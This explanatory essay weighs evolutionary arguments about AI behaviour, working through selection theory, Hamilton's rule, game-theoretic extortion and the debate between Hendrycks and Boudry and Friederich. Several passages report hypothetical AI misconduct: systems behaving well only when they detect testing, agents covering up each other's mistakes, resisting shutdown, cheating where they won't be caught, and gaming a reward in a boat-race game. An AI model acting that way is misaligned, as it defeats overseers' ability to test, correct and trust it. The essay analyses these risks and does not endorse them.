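# How much weight evolutionary arguments deserve in predictions about AI behavior

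## The evolutionary arguments about AI and the ideas they rest on

Evolutionary arguments about artificial intelligence use the theory of natural selection, which biologists developed to explain living things, to predict how AI systems will behave. They are almost as old as the theory. Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Four years later, the novelist Samuel Butler forecast in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper, that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world. Butler expected the machines to be free of avarice, ambition and other evil passions, and to treat people kindly because they would depend on people to exist, but he nevertheless called for the destruction of every machine.

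Present-day writers still draw opposite forecasts from the one theory. Four arguments account for most of the debate.

- Competition will select selfish AI. Companies and governments keep and copy whichever systems do best against their rivals' systems, and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, whose case Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, set out and criticize, expects the winners to be systems that look after their own survival and power.
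- Selection favors cooperation. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, hold that natural selection is very likely to produce mutualism, a relationship between two species from which both gain fitness, and since AI depends on people for its energy, chips and upkeep, they think mutualism far likelier than competition here too.
- AI did not evolve, so it lacks drives of its own. Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* that animals have a survival instinct because natural selection gave them one, and that AI, which never went through natural selection, can be intelligent without it.
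- AI training resembles evolution, so it will miss its target as evolution did. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) recounts, expect humanity to lose control of superhuman AI by default, and they point out that evolution selected humans purely for reproduction and ended up with people who use contraception.

The participants in this dispute all accept evolutionary theory but disagree about how it applies to AI. Hendrycks starts from the premise that AI systems undergo selection and concludes that selection favors selfish ones. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) starts from much the same premise but concludes that selection favors submissive systems, because people select AI for being useful. On this view, the remaining risk is flattery rather than conquest. In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels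 and Szathmáry were still arguing with the philosopher Maarten Boudry over how close AI is to uncontrolled evolution, although both sides agree that such evolution would be a grave threat.

Instrumental convergence often appears alongside these arguments but is separate from them. It is the claim that agents with many different goals would all seek survival and resources as means to those goals, since a switched-off system can't pursue any goal. This claim doesn't rely on selection, so it could be right even if every evolutionary argument failed. An AI system's resistance to shutdown is therefore not by itself a sign that AI is evolving.

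### Natural selection from the beginning

Natural selection is change in a population caused by some heritable variants leaving more copies than others. In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's account to three principles, now known as Lewontin's conditions. Individuals differ (variation), the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness), and parents that contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring that do so as well (heredity).

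One of his examples involves molecules rather than organisms. Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA, a chain molecule that can serve as a template for copies of itself, into a test tube with the enzyme and raw materials for copying it. Copying mistakes produced mutants, one of which resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the ordinary RNA doubled in number every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0 minutes. If the two start out equal in number, then after 41 minutes the ordinary type has doubled ten times and the mutant twenty and a half times. Although the molecules don't want anything, the mutant is then ahead by about 1,450 to one.

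Without the chemical, both types doubled every minute and neither gained on the other. Fitness, the expected number of copies or descendants a variant leaves, therefore depends on the environment, and it does not measure any other kind of merit. The chemical is a selection pressure, meaning a feature of the environment that makes some variants leave more copies than others. In an example the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith gives in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, an organism with an equal chance of leaving no offspring or ten has an expected number of five, however many it actually leaves. Most theorists attribute differences that come from luck alone to drift, not selection.

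Much of the relevance of Lewontin's conditions to AI comes from what they leave out. He specified no mechanism of inheritance, so cultural transmission counts. He also did not require scarcity. Two bacterial strains with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. Variation does not have to arise at random, as Godfrey-Smith points out, so variants that an engineer designed can count. The conditions allow a human breeder to do the selecting. Dog breeding meets all three, as Boudry and Friederich observe, and it has produced both meek, obedient dogs and fighting dogs, depending on what the breeders wanted.

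Domestication is selection in which humans control reproduction and choose the traits. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call it the "breeder" scenario and contrast it with an "ecosystem" scenario of blind selection, in which no one chooses the traits and whatever persists and spreads prevails. Both scenarios meet Lewontin's conditions for evolution.

Showing that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions gives a reason to expect the population of AI systems to change, but it doesn't show in which direction. Predicting the direction requires knowing what makes an AI system leave more copies in the environment where it operates, and the conditions don't specify that. People on both sides of the debate sometimes overestimate what meeting the conditions establishes.

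Godfrey-Smith describes populations that meet all three conditions but don't change, because inheritance offsets the effect of fitness differences. Suppose two large animals have three offspring and two small animals have one, but one of the large pair's offspring is small. The next generation again has two large animals and two small ones. An AI population could stay the same in a similar way if users favored flattering models while developers trained some of the flattery out of each successor.

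### How developers make and replace a language model

Much of the current debate concerns large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and AI agents. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the network predicts enormous amounts of text, one fragment of a word at a time, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made each prediction better. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model answers questions or attempts tasks, human raters or automatic checks score the attempts, and gradient descent makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The developer compares candidate versions, picks one, and releases it, either by running many identical copies on its servers or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. Some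 months later, the developer releases a successor, which may start from the old weights or from new ones but is usually built with much of the same data, code and know-how. The developer eventually retires the older model.

Gradient descent adjusts a single set of weights, without a population of competing copies that reproduce. Selection in Lewontin's sense happens outside the training run, when developers choose among candidate models and customers choose among products. Yudkowsky and Soares compare human evolution with gradient descent, while Hendrycks's argument about competition concerns this selection by developers and customers. Evidence about one process may have little bearing on the other.

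### What AI systems could inherit

Lewontin's conditions apply to anything that leaves copies, and AI has several candidates for the unit of selection. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, use the lineage, meaning a model and the models derived from it. Lineages replicate through deployment and distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another. They vary through training and compete for computing resources, capital and attention. Other candidate units are smaller or looser than a lineage.

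| What carries over | How copies spread | Where the variation comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Companies run them on servers; users download them | Separate training runs |
| Fine-tunes (models that someone has trained further for a special purpose) | Users download them and build on them | The choice of extra training data and goals |
| Prompts (written instructions that steer a model) | People and programs share and reuse them | Rewording, by people or by models |
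| Agent code (software that lets a model use tools and act over many steps) | Developers copy and adapt it | Edits, many of them now by AI |
| Design ideas | Publication, imitation, staff who change employers | Research |

These candidates meet the conditions to very different degrees. Weights copy almost perfectly, which provides heredity, but a million identical copies of one model contain no variation for selection to act on. Boudry and Friederich count most computer viruses as a marginal case of natural selection because some spread more than others but they have no source of new variants. Design ideas vary a great deal, but they also pass freely between competing companies, so lineages merge and it becomes hard to say which one a success belongs to. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens as this happens, and also when engineers replace a design wholesale instead of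 modifying it in small steps.

AI systems that help design their successors could also pass traits to them without anyone copying weights. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), Harris expects the traits of future systems to depend partly on how well earlier systems design and propagate their descendants, with humans deciding, at least at first, which lineages receive computing resources. Rana and Singh, in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), therefore want risk assessors to examine the whole agentic system around a model as well as the model.

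The choice of unit can change the forecast, because selection on one unit may oppose selection on another. Lewontin describes a mutant particle in the mold *Aspergillus* that outcompetes the normal particle inside the cell by holding back its replication, but kills any mold that carries only the mutant kind. A prompt could similarly spread quickly because it gets models to produce outrageous posts, while the model that runs it loses customers. The claim "AI is evolving" cannot be tested until it specifies what is spreading, as "prompts that produce outrage are spreading faster than prompts that do not" does.

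### Two senses of "selfish"

The biologist Richard Dawkins made the phrase "selfish gene" famous in 1976, and the word "selfish" has caused confusion ever since. He used it as a metaphor for replicator selfishness, the tendency of something that gets copied to have effects that get it copied, with no motive implied. Behavioral selfishness, which is what most people mean by the word, is conduct that advances an agent's own survival, resources or power at others' expense. Biologists and philosophers keep the two apart by distinguishing the replicator, such as a gene, from the interactor, such as the animal that carries it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes the interactor as the entity that meets its environment as a cohesive whole and so causes some replicators to be copied more than others.

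A gene that is selfish as a replicator can make its bearer behave with complete generosity. For example, a rare gene might make an animal give its life to save three full siblings. Each sibling has an even chance of having inherited the gene from the same parent. The animal's death destroys one copy, but the rescue saves one and a half copies on average, so the gene spreads. A gene can also be selfish in both senses, like one that disposes a male lion to kill cubs that another male fathered.

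Domesticated animals also show this gap. One could say that the genes of cocker spaniels manipulate breeders into copying them by producing floppy ears. Boudry and Friederich, who give this example, consider that description misleading, though not strictly wrong, because the breeders' preferences already explain the ears. One could describe a popular chatbot in the same way. If people keep and copy it because it helps them, its helpfulness makes it a successful replicator, but that success doesn't show whether it would take resources from anyone.

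An argument that runs from "selection favors selfish replicators" to "selection will produce selfish AI" is missing a step. The claim about replicators is close to a definition and is as true of spaniels as of lions, so it doesn't by itself predict how AI systems will behave. The prediction also requires that, in the environment where AI systems spread, harming or exploiting others gets a system copied more than serving them does. That may be true, but it is a claim about markets, developers and security, and it needs evidence about them.

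### Weight as a likelihood ratio

The weight an argument deserves is how far it should move a careful person's expectations. Probability theory measures this with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the forecast is true divided by its probability if the forecast is false. The rule for using this ratio is simplest when probabilities are written as odds.

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

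Suppose someone gives a forecast a 20% chance, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 raises the odds to 0.30, and the probability to 0.30/1.30, or about 23%. Evidence with a ratio of 5 raises the odds to 1.25, and the probability to about 56%. A ratio of 1 leaves the probability at 20%, however vivid the evidence. A ratio below 1 lowers the probability, so a ratio of one fifth would reduce it from 20% to about 5%.

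When the evidence is an argument, its weight depends on how easily people could have produced an equally persuasive one had the forecast been false. Suppose there is a 90% chance that some capable writer makes a plausible evolutionary case for selfish AI in advance if AI turns out selfish, and a 75% chance if it turns out harmless. These invented figures give a ratio of 1.2, so the existence of the case would raise a 20% estimate that AI will be selfish to about 23%. A style of argument that yields either conclusion equally easily has a ratio near 1. In a single letter, Butler derived the supremacy, kindness and freedom from passion of machines from one analogy, which is a reason to doubt loose analogies between machines and organisms.

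Allowing opposite outcomes counts less against an evolutionary argument if the argument specifies when each would occur. Lo and Zhao built a mathematical model in which selection can favor AI that helps humans, provided that people accurately direct their support to the systems that have helped them and that AI continues to need that support. If either condition fails, the advantage can disappear. Because the model permits both outcomes, its existence alone is little reason to change a prediction about AI behavior. But it identifies observations that could be much more likely under one outcome than the other, such as how well people can tell a helpful system from one that only appears helpful.

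Ratios multiply only when the pieces of evidence are independent, given the forecast. Two independent arguments with ratios of 1.2 each would raise the 20% to about 26%. Two essays that rest on the same comparison between chatbots and predators are closer to one argument published twice, and reading it ten times gives no more reason to believe it than reading it once.

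## What the mathematics of selection says about selfishness and cooperation

Since the 1960s, evolutionary biologists have worked out mathematically when selection favors an individual that helps others at its own expense. Their equations apply to anything that leaves copies of itself, so both sides of the AI debate can appeal to them. The most general is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970.

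### The Price equation

The equation splits the change in a population's average trait, from one generation to the next, into two parts.

change in the average trait = selection + transmission

Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives the version in symbols:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is a parent's value for some trait, such as its size, or 1 if it helps others and 0 if it doesn't. Its relative fitness, w, is its share of the offspring divided by its share of the parents, so w averages 1. Δz is the offspring's trait value minus the parent's. E is the average over all parents, and Cov is covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. The selection term is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more offspring. The transmission term is the average difference between parents and offspring, weighted by each parent's number of offspring.

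Suppose two equally common families of chatbots score 6 and 4 on a ten-point scale of flattery, and the first family produces 60% of the successors because users prefer it. Selection alone would raise the average from 5 to 5.2. If developers also train half a point of flattery out of every successor, the transmission term is −0.5 and the average falls to 4.7.

The Price equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it holds for any two generations but predicts nothing. Critics have compared it to a footballer who, when asked how his team will win, says it will score more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly this, and he values the equation as a general definition of selection. A forecast also needs a model of how an individual's behavior affects the number of copies it leaves.

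### Hamilton's rule

The biologist W. D. Hamilton supplied such a model in 1964. A helper gives up c units of its own fitness, and its partner gains b units. Hamilton was thinking of relatives, but a more general version of his result uses assortment, the degree to which helpers interact with each other more often than they would by chance. *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation* (Cohen, Lewin-Epstein and colleagues, 2021) describes a model in which a fraction r of individuals each meet a partner of their own type and the rest meet partners at random. If helpers make up a fraction p of the population, a helper's partner is another helper with probability r + (1 − r)p, and a non-helper's partner is a helper with probability (1 − r)p. The average fitness of each type is then:

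helpers: baseline − c + b[r + (1 − r)p]

non-helpers: baseline + b(1 − r)p

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves rb − c. Helping spreads if rb is greater than c, which is Hamilton's rule. The baseline and p cancel out, so in this model whether helping spreads doesn't depend on how common helpers already are.

Take a population in which half the individuals are helpers, baseline fitness is 10, and helping costs 1 and gives the partner 3.

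| | Random pairing (r = 0) | Assortment of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Helper's chance of a helpful partner | 50% | 75% |
| Non-helper's chance of a helpful partner | 50% | 25% |
| Helpers' average fitness | 10 − 1 + 1.5 = 10.5 | 10 − 1 + 2.25 = 11.25 |
| Non-helpers' average fitness | 10 + 1.5 = 11.5 | 10 + 0.75 = 10.75 |
| Helpers in the next generation | 47.7% | 51.1% |

The threshold is an assortment of one third, where both types average 11. Under random pairing, helpers continue to decline, and after about 46 generations they make up less than 1% of the population. Everyone would have been better off if helping had spread, because a population of helpers averages 12 and a population of non-helpers averages 10.

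Kinship produces assortment because relatives tend to share the genes for helping, but other things produce it too. Fletcher and Doebeli (2008), in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, treat assortment as the most fundamental requirement. Fixed neighborhoods can provide enough of it. In one well-known model, which Cohen and colleagues also describe, individuals interact only with their k neighbors on a network, and helping can evolve if the ratio of benefit to cost, b/c, exceeds k. If the benefit is three times the cost, helping would spread among individuals with two neighbors but not among those with four. But according to *Close spatial arrangement of mutants favors and disfavors fixation*, this result holds for a process in which an individual dies and its neighbors compete for the vacant place, and only when the game has very small effects on fitness.

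Under Hamilton's rule, selection can also favor harm. Gardner points out that r can be negative, which happens when individuals resemble their partners less than they resemble the average member of the population. If r is −0.5 and an act lowers the actor's fitness by 1 and its partner's by 3, then b is −3 and rb is 1.5. This is more than the actor's loss of 1, so selection favors spite.

The simple rule assumes that the effects of helping add up, so that help is worth the same to a helper as to anyone else. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) covers cases where they don't. Suppose two helpers who meet each gain an extra 4 from working together, and pairing is still random. Helpers then average 9 + 7p and non-helpers 10 + 3p, where p is the share of helpers in the population, so helping spreads if p is above a quarter and dies out if it is below. Two populations with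 the same payoffs and mixing can therefore end up at opposite extremes because they started with different shares of helpers.

Biologists still dispute how general Hamilton's rule is. One school defines b and c as the slopes of a straight line fitted to data on who helped and who reproduced. With those definitions the rule always gets the direction of change right, but *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* (Allen, 2025) points out that the statistician must know the direction before fitting the line, so the method yields no new predictions. Hamilton's rule can inform a forecast about AI only if the forecaster estimates b, c and r independently of the outcome.

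### Repeated play, reputation, partner choice and punishment

Helping can also spread under random pairing if individuals choose whom to help. Suppose reciprocators help everyone except partners they know to be non-helpers, and they recognize a non-helper with probability w (a different quantity from the w in the Price equation). In a population of reciprocators, each gains b − c per encounter, while a lone non-helper gains (1 − w)b on average, because it gets help only when its partner doesn't recognize it. Reciprocators do better if wb is greater than c, the condition that *Evolution of Cooperation* derives. This condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with the probability of recognition in place of assortment.

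The knowledge can come from earlier rounds with the same partner (repeated play) or from what others report (reputation). It has to be accurate, because a non-helper that passes for a helper lowers w. Lo and Zhao set a similar condition, that people must direct their support to the AI systems that really helped them.

Reciprocity is hard to establish among non-helpers because a lone reciprocator gives help that nobody returns. A population of non-helpers is therefore also stable. If help adds 3 units to the recipient's fitness and takes 1 from the helper's, and the probability w that a pair interacts again is 0.5, reciprocators spread only once they make up more than half the population. If w is 0.9, they need to make up only about 6%.

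Partner choice works through assortment. If helpers can leave bad partners and find good ones, they meet each other more often, and r rises.

Under random pairing, punishment makes selection favor helping if non-helpers lose more from being punished, on average, than helpers lose by helping. But punishers usually lose something too, so an individual that helps and leaves the punishing to others does better than one that does both. Herold (2010), in *Carrot or Stick*, modeled people who interact within separate groups and found that a preference for punishing hostile behavior either vanishes or takes over the population, whereas a preference for rewarding friendly behavior survives only alongside self-interest. A large enough penalty for not conforming can make selection favor any conduct, including conduct that benefits nobody.

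### The folk theorem

Game theorists study repeated play mostly through the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player 0. Whatever the other player does, defecting pays more in a single round. If the players meet once, or for a number of rounds they know in advance, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, as *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* notes. (An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone.)

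Suppose instead that the game is open-ended. Each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another, so the players can expect ten rounds on average, and each will defect forever once the other defects. Continued cooperation earns a player 30 points on average. Cheating at once earns 5 points and then 1 point in each of an expected nine further rounds, or 14 in all. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, and it remains one as long as the chance of another round is at least one half.

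The same threat can sustain very different arrangements. Suppose one player defects every second round while the other always cooperates. The first averages about 4 points a round and the second about 1.5. The exploited player still gets more than the 1 point a round from endless defection, and with a 90% chance of another round, this arrangement is also an equilibrium. Mutual defection from the start is an equilibrium too. According to the folk theorem, if the players are patient enough, repeated play can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more, on average, than the worst the others could force on them.

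The folk theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but not that it is likely. It doesn't favor a forecast that AI agents which deal with each other repeatedly will cooperate over a forecast that one of them will exploit the rest. Choosing between these forecasts requires a theory of which equilibrium a population reaches. *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* warns that evolution can follow a complicated path when there are several equilibria.

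### Extortion and generosity

For a while in 2012, the theory seemed to favor exploiters. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered strategies that let one player fix a relationship between both players' long-run scores, whatever the opponent does. They called these zero-determinant strategies, after a step in the proof. Each consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

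In one example, the extortioner cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after being exploited, 7/26 after exploiting the opponent, and never after mutual defection. Over a long game, the extortioner's average score exceeds 1 by exactly three times as much as the opponent's does, so the opponent can raise its own score only by raising the extortioner's three times as much. The opponent's best reply is to cooperate every time, which earns it about 1.91 a round and the extortioner about 3.73. Mutual cooperation would have given both 3. Press and Dyson simulated opponents that improved their own scores by small steps, roughly as evolution might, and every one of them ended up cooperating fully. An opponent that realizes the extortioner might change its strategy has a reason to refuse, although refusing lowers both scores.

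These results concern two players, but in a population, extortioners also meet each other. When they do, each one's gain above 1 has to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. Two extortioners therefore score 1 apiece, so extortion becomes less profitable as it spreads.

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied such populations mathematically and by simulation. Their game had the same payoffs as the worked example, where a player who helps loses 1 and the partner gains 3, so mutual cooperation earns each player 2 and mutual defection earns nothing. Individuals tended to copy strategies that scored well. Populations of 100 that began with extortion moved to what Stewart and Plotkin call generous strategies. A generous player cooperates fully with a cooperator and punishes an opponent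 who defects only mildly, accepting a bigger loss than the opponent takes.

Generous players spread through a population even though they never outscore an opponent. One such player falls short of the full-cooperation payoff by one and a half times as much as its opponent does. Against an opponent that always defects, it cooperates in about 18% of rounds, so the defector averages 0.55 a round and the generous player averages −0.18. But two generous players earn 2 each per round, so in a population made up mostly of generous players, the defector outscores each generous opponent but has a lower average payoff than the generous players do.

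In a large population, generous strategies resist replacement only if they lose less than about twice what the opponent loses. When Stewart and Plotkin let mutation produce any strategy that remembers one round, the population spent more than 100 times as long near these robust generous strategies as expected by chance. Very small populations, however, had many extortioners and hardly any generous players. In a population of two, for example, a player who outscores its partner also outscores the population average.

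Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, also find that within one reasonably large population, extortion can help cooperation get started, but evolution does not settle on it. But between two populations that evolve in response to each other, such as a host species and the microbes inside it, extortion does particularly well, and the more slowly evolving population benefits. People and AI systems are closer to two populations than to one, so Stewart and Plotkin's result is weak support for expecting AI to be generous to people.

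People sometimes give in to extortion. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which human subjects played against computer programs. The extortionate program outscored the generous one when the game was long enough and the subjects knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate computer players finished with an average above the mutual-cooperation score. The program gained points rather than offspring, so the experiments don't show whether people would keep using such a program if they were free to stop.

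Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of computer tournaments and found none that did well across the different kinds of tournament. Which strategy wins depends on the other strategies present, the length of the game and the rate of errors, so a forecaster would have to know all of these to predict the winner.

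### Selection does not always maximize fitness

Some evolutionary arguments about AI assume that selection will eventually produce whatever system is best at spreading. The fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930, seems to support them. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* derives a simple version of the theorem from the Price equation by using fitness as the trait. If offspring have exactly their parents' fitness, the transmission term disappears, leaving the following equation.

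change in average fitness = variance in fitness ÷ average fitness

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it can't be negative and average fitness can't fall. If half a population has a fitness of 10 and the other half has 12, the average is 11 and the variance is 1, and the next generation averages 11.09. Average fitness keeps rising until only the fittest type is left.

This version of the theorem holds only if there is no mutation and each type's fitness stays the same as the population changes. The worked example under random pairing has no mutation, but it breaks the second condition. Selection in favor of non-helpers would by itself raise average fitness by 0.023 in the first generation, as the formula gives. But selection also leaves fewer helpers, so everyone receives 0.068 less help, and average fitness falls from 11 to about 10.95 and keeps falling as selection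 continues.

A type's success also depends on how often mutation makes its offspring defective. If a fast type leaves 12 offspring with 40% defective, and a slower type leaves 10 with 10% defective, the slower type wins by 9 sound offspring to 7.2. If the defect rates were 5% and 1%, the fast type would win by 11.4 to 9.9. Biologists call the slower type's win "survival of the flattest" because they picture fitness as height in a landscape, where the fast type sits on a sharp peak from which any mutation leads steeply down, while the slower type sits on a low plateau.

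Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007), in *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, tested the idea with two populations of vesicular stomatitis virus that they had first grown in the same conditions for about 100 generations. Measurements of 1,000 individuals from each showed that population A contained the fastest growers but also a long tail of poor ones, while population B clustered around the middle. When the two competed from equal starting numbers, A won. When the researchers added a chemical that causes mutations, B did better as the dose rose, and it won above roughly 30 micrograms per milliliter. A second such chemical also shifted the balance toward B.

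B's genes kept varying more than A's under treatment, which counts against the explanation that B was simply better at keeping the chemical out of its genes. In a separate test, the researchers passed 24 lines of each virus through tiny populations, where selection can't remove harmful mutations. They estimated that such a mutation cut fitness by 0.44 on average in A and by 0.06 in B. This is a clean demonstration, though in only one virus. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* reports the same tendency in software.

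It is less clear how far this carries over to AI. Mutations in DNA are small, undirected and roughly reversible, whereas an engineer or an AI system that designs a successor makes large, deliberate changes that may never be undone. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* therefore drops the assumption that a population of AIs settles into a steady state. The narrower lesson does carry over, which is that the system that spreads fastest today need not be the one whose descendants prevail, particularly if its successors are often worse than it is.

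### From the equations to a forecast

Hamilton's rule can predict whether selection favors helping only after someone has supplied the payoffs and the structure of the population. Two people who accept the mathematics can therefore make opposite predictions about AI. Suppose both think that helping reduces the helper's fitness by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3. If one puts assortment at 0.2 and the other at 0.5, the first should predict that selection opposes helping and the second that selection favors it. To change a forecast, evidence would have to bear on who gains from an AI system's help, how many copies the system loses by helping, and which systems it deals with.

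A forecaster also has to specify who receives the help. In Hamilton's rule, b is the benefit to the partner, and the rule omits effects on anyone outside the interaction. AI agents that run on copies of one model and deal mostly with each other would have high assortment, so a tendency to help one another could spread easily among them. If they helped by covering up each other's mistakes, this would still count as cooperation in the equations, but the people relying on those agents would be worse off.

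## The argument that competition will select selfish AI, and the reply from domestication

Whether selection favors helping depends on the payoffs, and in 2023 Dan Hendrycks explained why he expects them to favor AI systems that don't help people. His argument has three premises. First, competition among companies and among militaries will make natural selection a dominant force in AI development. Second, natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior. Third, the processes that lead animals and people to help each other will not lead AI systems to help people. If all three hold, selfish AI systems will outcompete any unselfish ones that developers build and become the most influential.

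### Competition as the selecting force

Hendrycks begins with how companies hand work over to AI. A company that lets an AI system run its advertising saves money. Its staff check the output closely at first but stop after a year without mistakes. The company then gives the system broader goals, access to bank accounts and authority over other AI systems. A competitor that keeps people in charge of every decision pays more and reacts more slowly, so it either does the same or falls behind.

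Competition also affects which systems the company keeps. Suppose two agents are identical except that one is told "don't break the law" and the other "don't get caught breaking the law". The second can do everything the first can, plus a few profitable things that are illegal, so a company that looks only at profit will tend to prefer it. But if customers, insurers and courts avoid or punish an agent known to cheat when it can, the company will lose business by using it. Hendrycks's conclusion is therefore most plausible where cheating is hard to detect or the fines are smaller than the gains.

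Self-preservation could spread without any system wanting to survive. If one AI system is easy to switch off, and a company relies on another so heavily for its daily operations that switching it off would be costly, the second is more likely to be running in five years, and developers are more likely to build on it.

Hendrycks thinks competition has been eroding safety for decades. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 with explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers then moved to systems that learn from data, which are more capable and much harder to understand. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but weaker evidence that competition will select selfish AI, since a system can be opaque without being selfish.

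### From selection to selfishness

To support the second premise, Hendrycks cites animals such as the cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests and leaves those birds to raise its young. He defines selfishness as behavior that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. By this definition, he says, an AI system that automates a task and leaves a worker jobless is often selfish.

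Under that definition, a cheap and obedient translation program can be selfish. This makes the premise easier to establish but weakens the conclusion, which now covers ordinary automation as well as AI systems that deceive people and seize power. Only the deceptive, power-seeking systems would cause the catastrophe Hendrycks warns about. To predict it, he has to show that deception and power-seeking in particular help AI systems spread.

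He does explain why people might fail to eliminate such traits. Human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without getting rid of it, because many aggressive people restrain themselves when they would be caught. An AI system that recognized when developers were testing it could likewise behave well during the tests, and selection would then remove only the systems that misbehaved where developers could see it.

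The third premise is that the usual sources of altruism would not lead AI systems to help people. Reciprocity requires each side to have something to offer, and Hendrycks expects AI systems to benefit less from people as AI becomes more capable, just as people now rarely cooperate with ravens. He also thinks kinship would work against people, because AI systems have a great deal in common with one another, while people are more closely related to cows than to any AI system. Competition between groups would reward cooperation within a group, but a group of AI systems has no reason to include people who add nothing to it.

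Hendrycks also considers the hope that more intelligent systems will reason their way to morality. This hope assumes that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths would be good for people if AI systems applied them, and that AI systems would act on them. He thinks it would be folly to stake humanity's future on all three assumptions.

His points about kinship are less decisive than they look, because Hamilton's rule requires only assortment, which people can supply by directing money and computing power to the AI systems that help them. His point about reciprocity is stronger, but it concerns a future in which people have little left to offer. For now, people own the chips, pay for the electricity and decide which models to copy. How worried we should be about this premise depends on how long that lasts.

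Hendrycks proposes several ways to counteract selection but expects none to be enough alone. He wants developers to design training objectives more carefully, since AI systems exploit loopholes. In a boat-racing game, one learned to circle through the same three targets for points instead of finishing the race. He suggests basing training objectives on a simulated "moral parliament", in which delegates for different moral theories bargain and vote on what the system should do. He also wants an artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks unacceptable actions, and tools for inspecting a system's internal workings. He thinks governments should regulate AI, and cooperative AI systems should band together to restrain those that exploit others.

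### How Darwinian is AI development?

Most of those remedies have people do the selecting, and Boudry and Friederich argue that people already do. In their view, Hendrycks switches between two definitions of natural selection. He shows that AI meets Lewontin's conditions, which dog breeding also meets, but then predicts the traits typical of blind selection. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between breeding and blind selection because it matters little to biological theory, but Boudry and Friederich think it determines which traits selection produces.

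They describe the difference more exactly using Godfrey-Smith's idea of Darwinian spaces. Each evolving population has a position along several dimensions, which shows how closely it resembles a textbook case of natural selection. Populations far from the textbook case still evolve, but natural selection explains less about their traits.

| Dimension | Textbook case | AI development |
|---|---|---|
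| Accuracy of copying | High but imperfect, with at most about one mutation per ten billion DNA letters copied | Almost perfect for digital files, so it is unclear whether copying errors will matter |
| Source of variation | Mutation and sexual recombination, without foresight | Largely designers, who can partly predict what a change will do |
| Size of steps | Mostly small changes, with correspondingly small effects on fitness | Small changes and complete redesigns |
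| Line of inheritance | One or two parents | Many sources, including rival companies |
| Who selects | No one | Developers, customers and regulators |

Boudry and Friederich list two more dimensions without working out what they imply for AI. One is reproductive specialization, such as the division between an animal's germ cells, which pass on its genes, and the rest of its body. A deployed chatbot resembles the rest of the body, because its successor normally comes from the developer's next training run and not from the copy that talks to customers. The other is how much success depends on an individual's own features. When a model spreads because its owner has a famous brand or sets a low price, selection on the model's own traits is weaker.

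AI development falls some way short of the textbook case on every one of these dimensions. But being less Darwinian doesn't make a process slower or safer. Bacteria can become resistant to antibiotics by taking in genes that other lineages have already evolved, and Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) describes how an AI system might find and adopt useful code in the same way. Boudry and Friederich expect such exchange to weaken natural selection, while their critics expect it to speed up adaptation, and both can be right. The table is evidence against expecting animal-like instincts in AI by default, but it has little bearing on how quickly AI might become dangerous in other ways.

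### Domestication and the market

Boudry and Friederich give more weight to who does the selecting than to any other dimension. By that measure, the house cat is only partly domesticated, since most cats choose their own mates. AI systems are thoroughly domesticated, because developers decide what to build and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to reject systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit.

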